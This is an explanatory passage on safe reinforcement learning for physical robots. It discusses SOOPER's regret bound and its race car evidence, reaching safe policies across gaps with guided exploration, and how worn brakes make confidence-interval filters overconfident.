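- The backup policy satisfies the cost limit from the start, and from every state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy.

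Regret is the total reward that the robot loses during training compared with the best permitted policy. Its upper bound after N runs is proportional to Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, the bound on the average loss per run would halve each time the number of runs quadrupled. But Γ grows as the robot collects data, and the bound on the average loss falls only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is only 3.7 for 10,000 runs. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how fast a real robot will learn, especially one with complicated dynamics.

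### The evidence from the race car

The race car experiment is the best evidence in this literature that a robot can improve on real hardware under such a restriction. The car roughly doubled the reward of its simulator-trained policy while its average cost stayed within the limit. Delays in the car's motors and tracking cameras, and the abrupt effect of hitting a tyre, fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. SOOPER's success suggests that it can work despite some violation of those assumptions, but five seeds are too few to show how often a training run would exceed the budget.

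Wendl and colleagues compared several methods in simulation on five tasks, starting them from the same backup policies. The tasks' dynamics differed from those in which the policies had trained. Only SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five. It also worked on a cart-pole task where its only input was three successive images of 64 by 64 pixels. For that task, it learned the dynamics of a compressed code from an existing image network, so it relied on the code retaining the information that mattered for safety.

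In another test, the backup policy came entirely from 2 million recorded steps, and SOOPER improved on it while staying within the limit. An engineer therefore doesn't always need a simulator, but recording 2 million steps at 60 a second would take more than nine hours of driving.

### Safe regions beyond a gap

Careful expansion can miss good policies that aren't connected to the known ones. Suppose a post stands in the vehicle's path. Steering 20° to the left or to the right avoids it, but steering less than 10° either way causes a collision. If the only known safe policy steers 20° to the left, ActSafe's definition adds policies that steer slightly less, until the angle approaches 10°. It can't reach the safe policies on the right in small steps, because the policies in between are unsafe.

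SOOPER's rule doesn't require a new policy to resemble an old one. If the model has learned from driving in an open hall how the vehicle turns right, it can predict a low cost for passing the post on the right, and the rule permits this immediately. A good dynamics model can let the vehicle switch to a very different policy, provided that the model's data cover the states the new policy would visit.

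A gap between states is harder to cross. A four-legged robot beside a ditch half a metre wide can practise longer and longer jumps on level ground until the model reliably predicts a jump of 0.6 m. But if the far side is loose gravel and the robot has only ever walked on concrete, the model can't predict whether the robot will keep its footing when it lands. Only landing on gravel would provide the data, and a cautious filter blocks that. Turchetta and colleagues' rover theorem allows for this limit, since it guarantees only finding what the rover can safely reach. Wendl and colleagues' theorem guarantees more, but only by assuming a backup policy that already copes as well as the best policy in every state, including those beyond the ditch.

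Someone therefore has to provide knowledge about the other side, for example by carrying the robot across or building a gravel pit in a laboratory. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a policy, called the guide, in a controlled environment where violations are acceptable. The guide receives no reward for any particular task but earns a bonus for moving to states far from its current one, while learning to respect a cost limit.

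On the real task, the guide collects the first data. A second policy, the student, imitates the guide at first and gradually becomes independent as it learns to act safely. One guide can help train students for many tasks. The accompanying proof shows that the guide also stays within the cost limit on the real task if the controlled environment reproduces everything that affects the cost and has a limit at least as strict. For the robot at the ditch, the laboratory's gravel must therefore behave like the real gravel.

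### When the robot changes

One reason As and colleagues give for learning in the real world is adaptation to a changing environment, but the theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER assume fixed dynamics. Both methods keep only the models that are consistent with all confidence intervals so far, so the set of plausible models can shrink but never grow. ActSafe also never removes a policy from its safe set.

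Keeping only the values shared by the earlier and later ranges worsens the false confidence that comes from mixing old and new recordings of a worn machine. Suppose the vehicle's early runs give a maximum deceleration between 0.95 and 1.05 m/s², and that after the brakes have faded to 0.8 m/s², all the recordings together give a range of 0.88 to 0.96 m/s². The two ranges overlap only between 0.95 and 0.96 m/s². At 2 m/s, a filter that relies on this overlap starts full braking 2.1 m from the wall, but the vehicle now needs 2.5 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s.

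Discarding old recordings lets the model follow the change, but it also removes data about situations the robot rarely meets. If the vehicle hasn't driven at 2 m/s for a month, it would have to work up from lower speeds again. The engineer can instead keep the old estimate and widen its range over time. If the lower limit falls by 0.01 m/s² a day, it reaches 0.8 m/s² after 15 days, and the vehicle again starts braking at 2.5 m. A braking test in an open area, where stopping late does no harm, would narrow the range.

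The daily rate is an assumption about wear, and a leaking brake line could make it wrong within minutes. The backup policy also needs testing, because it may rely on the same brakes.
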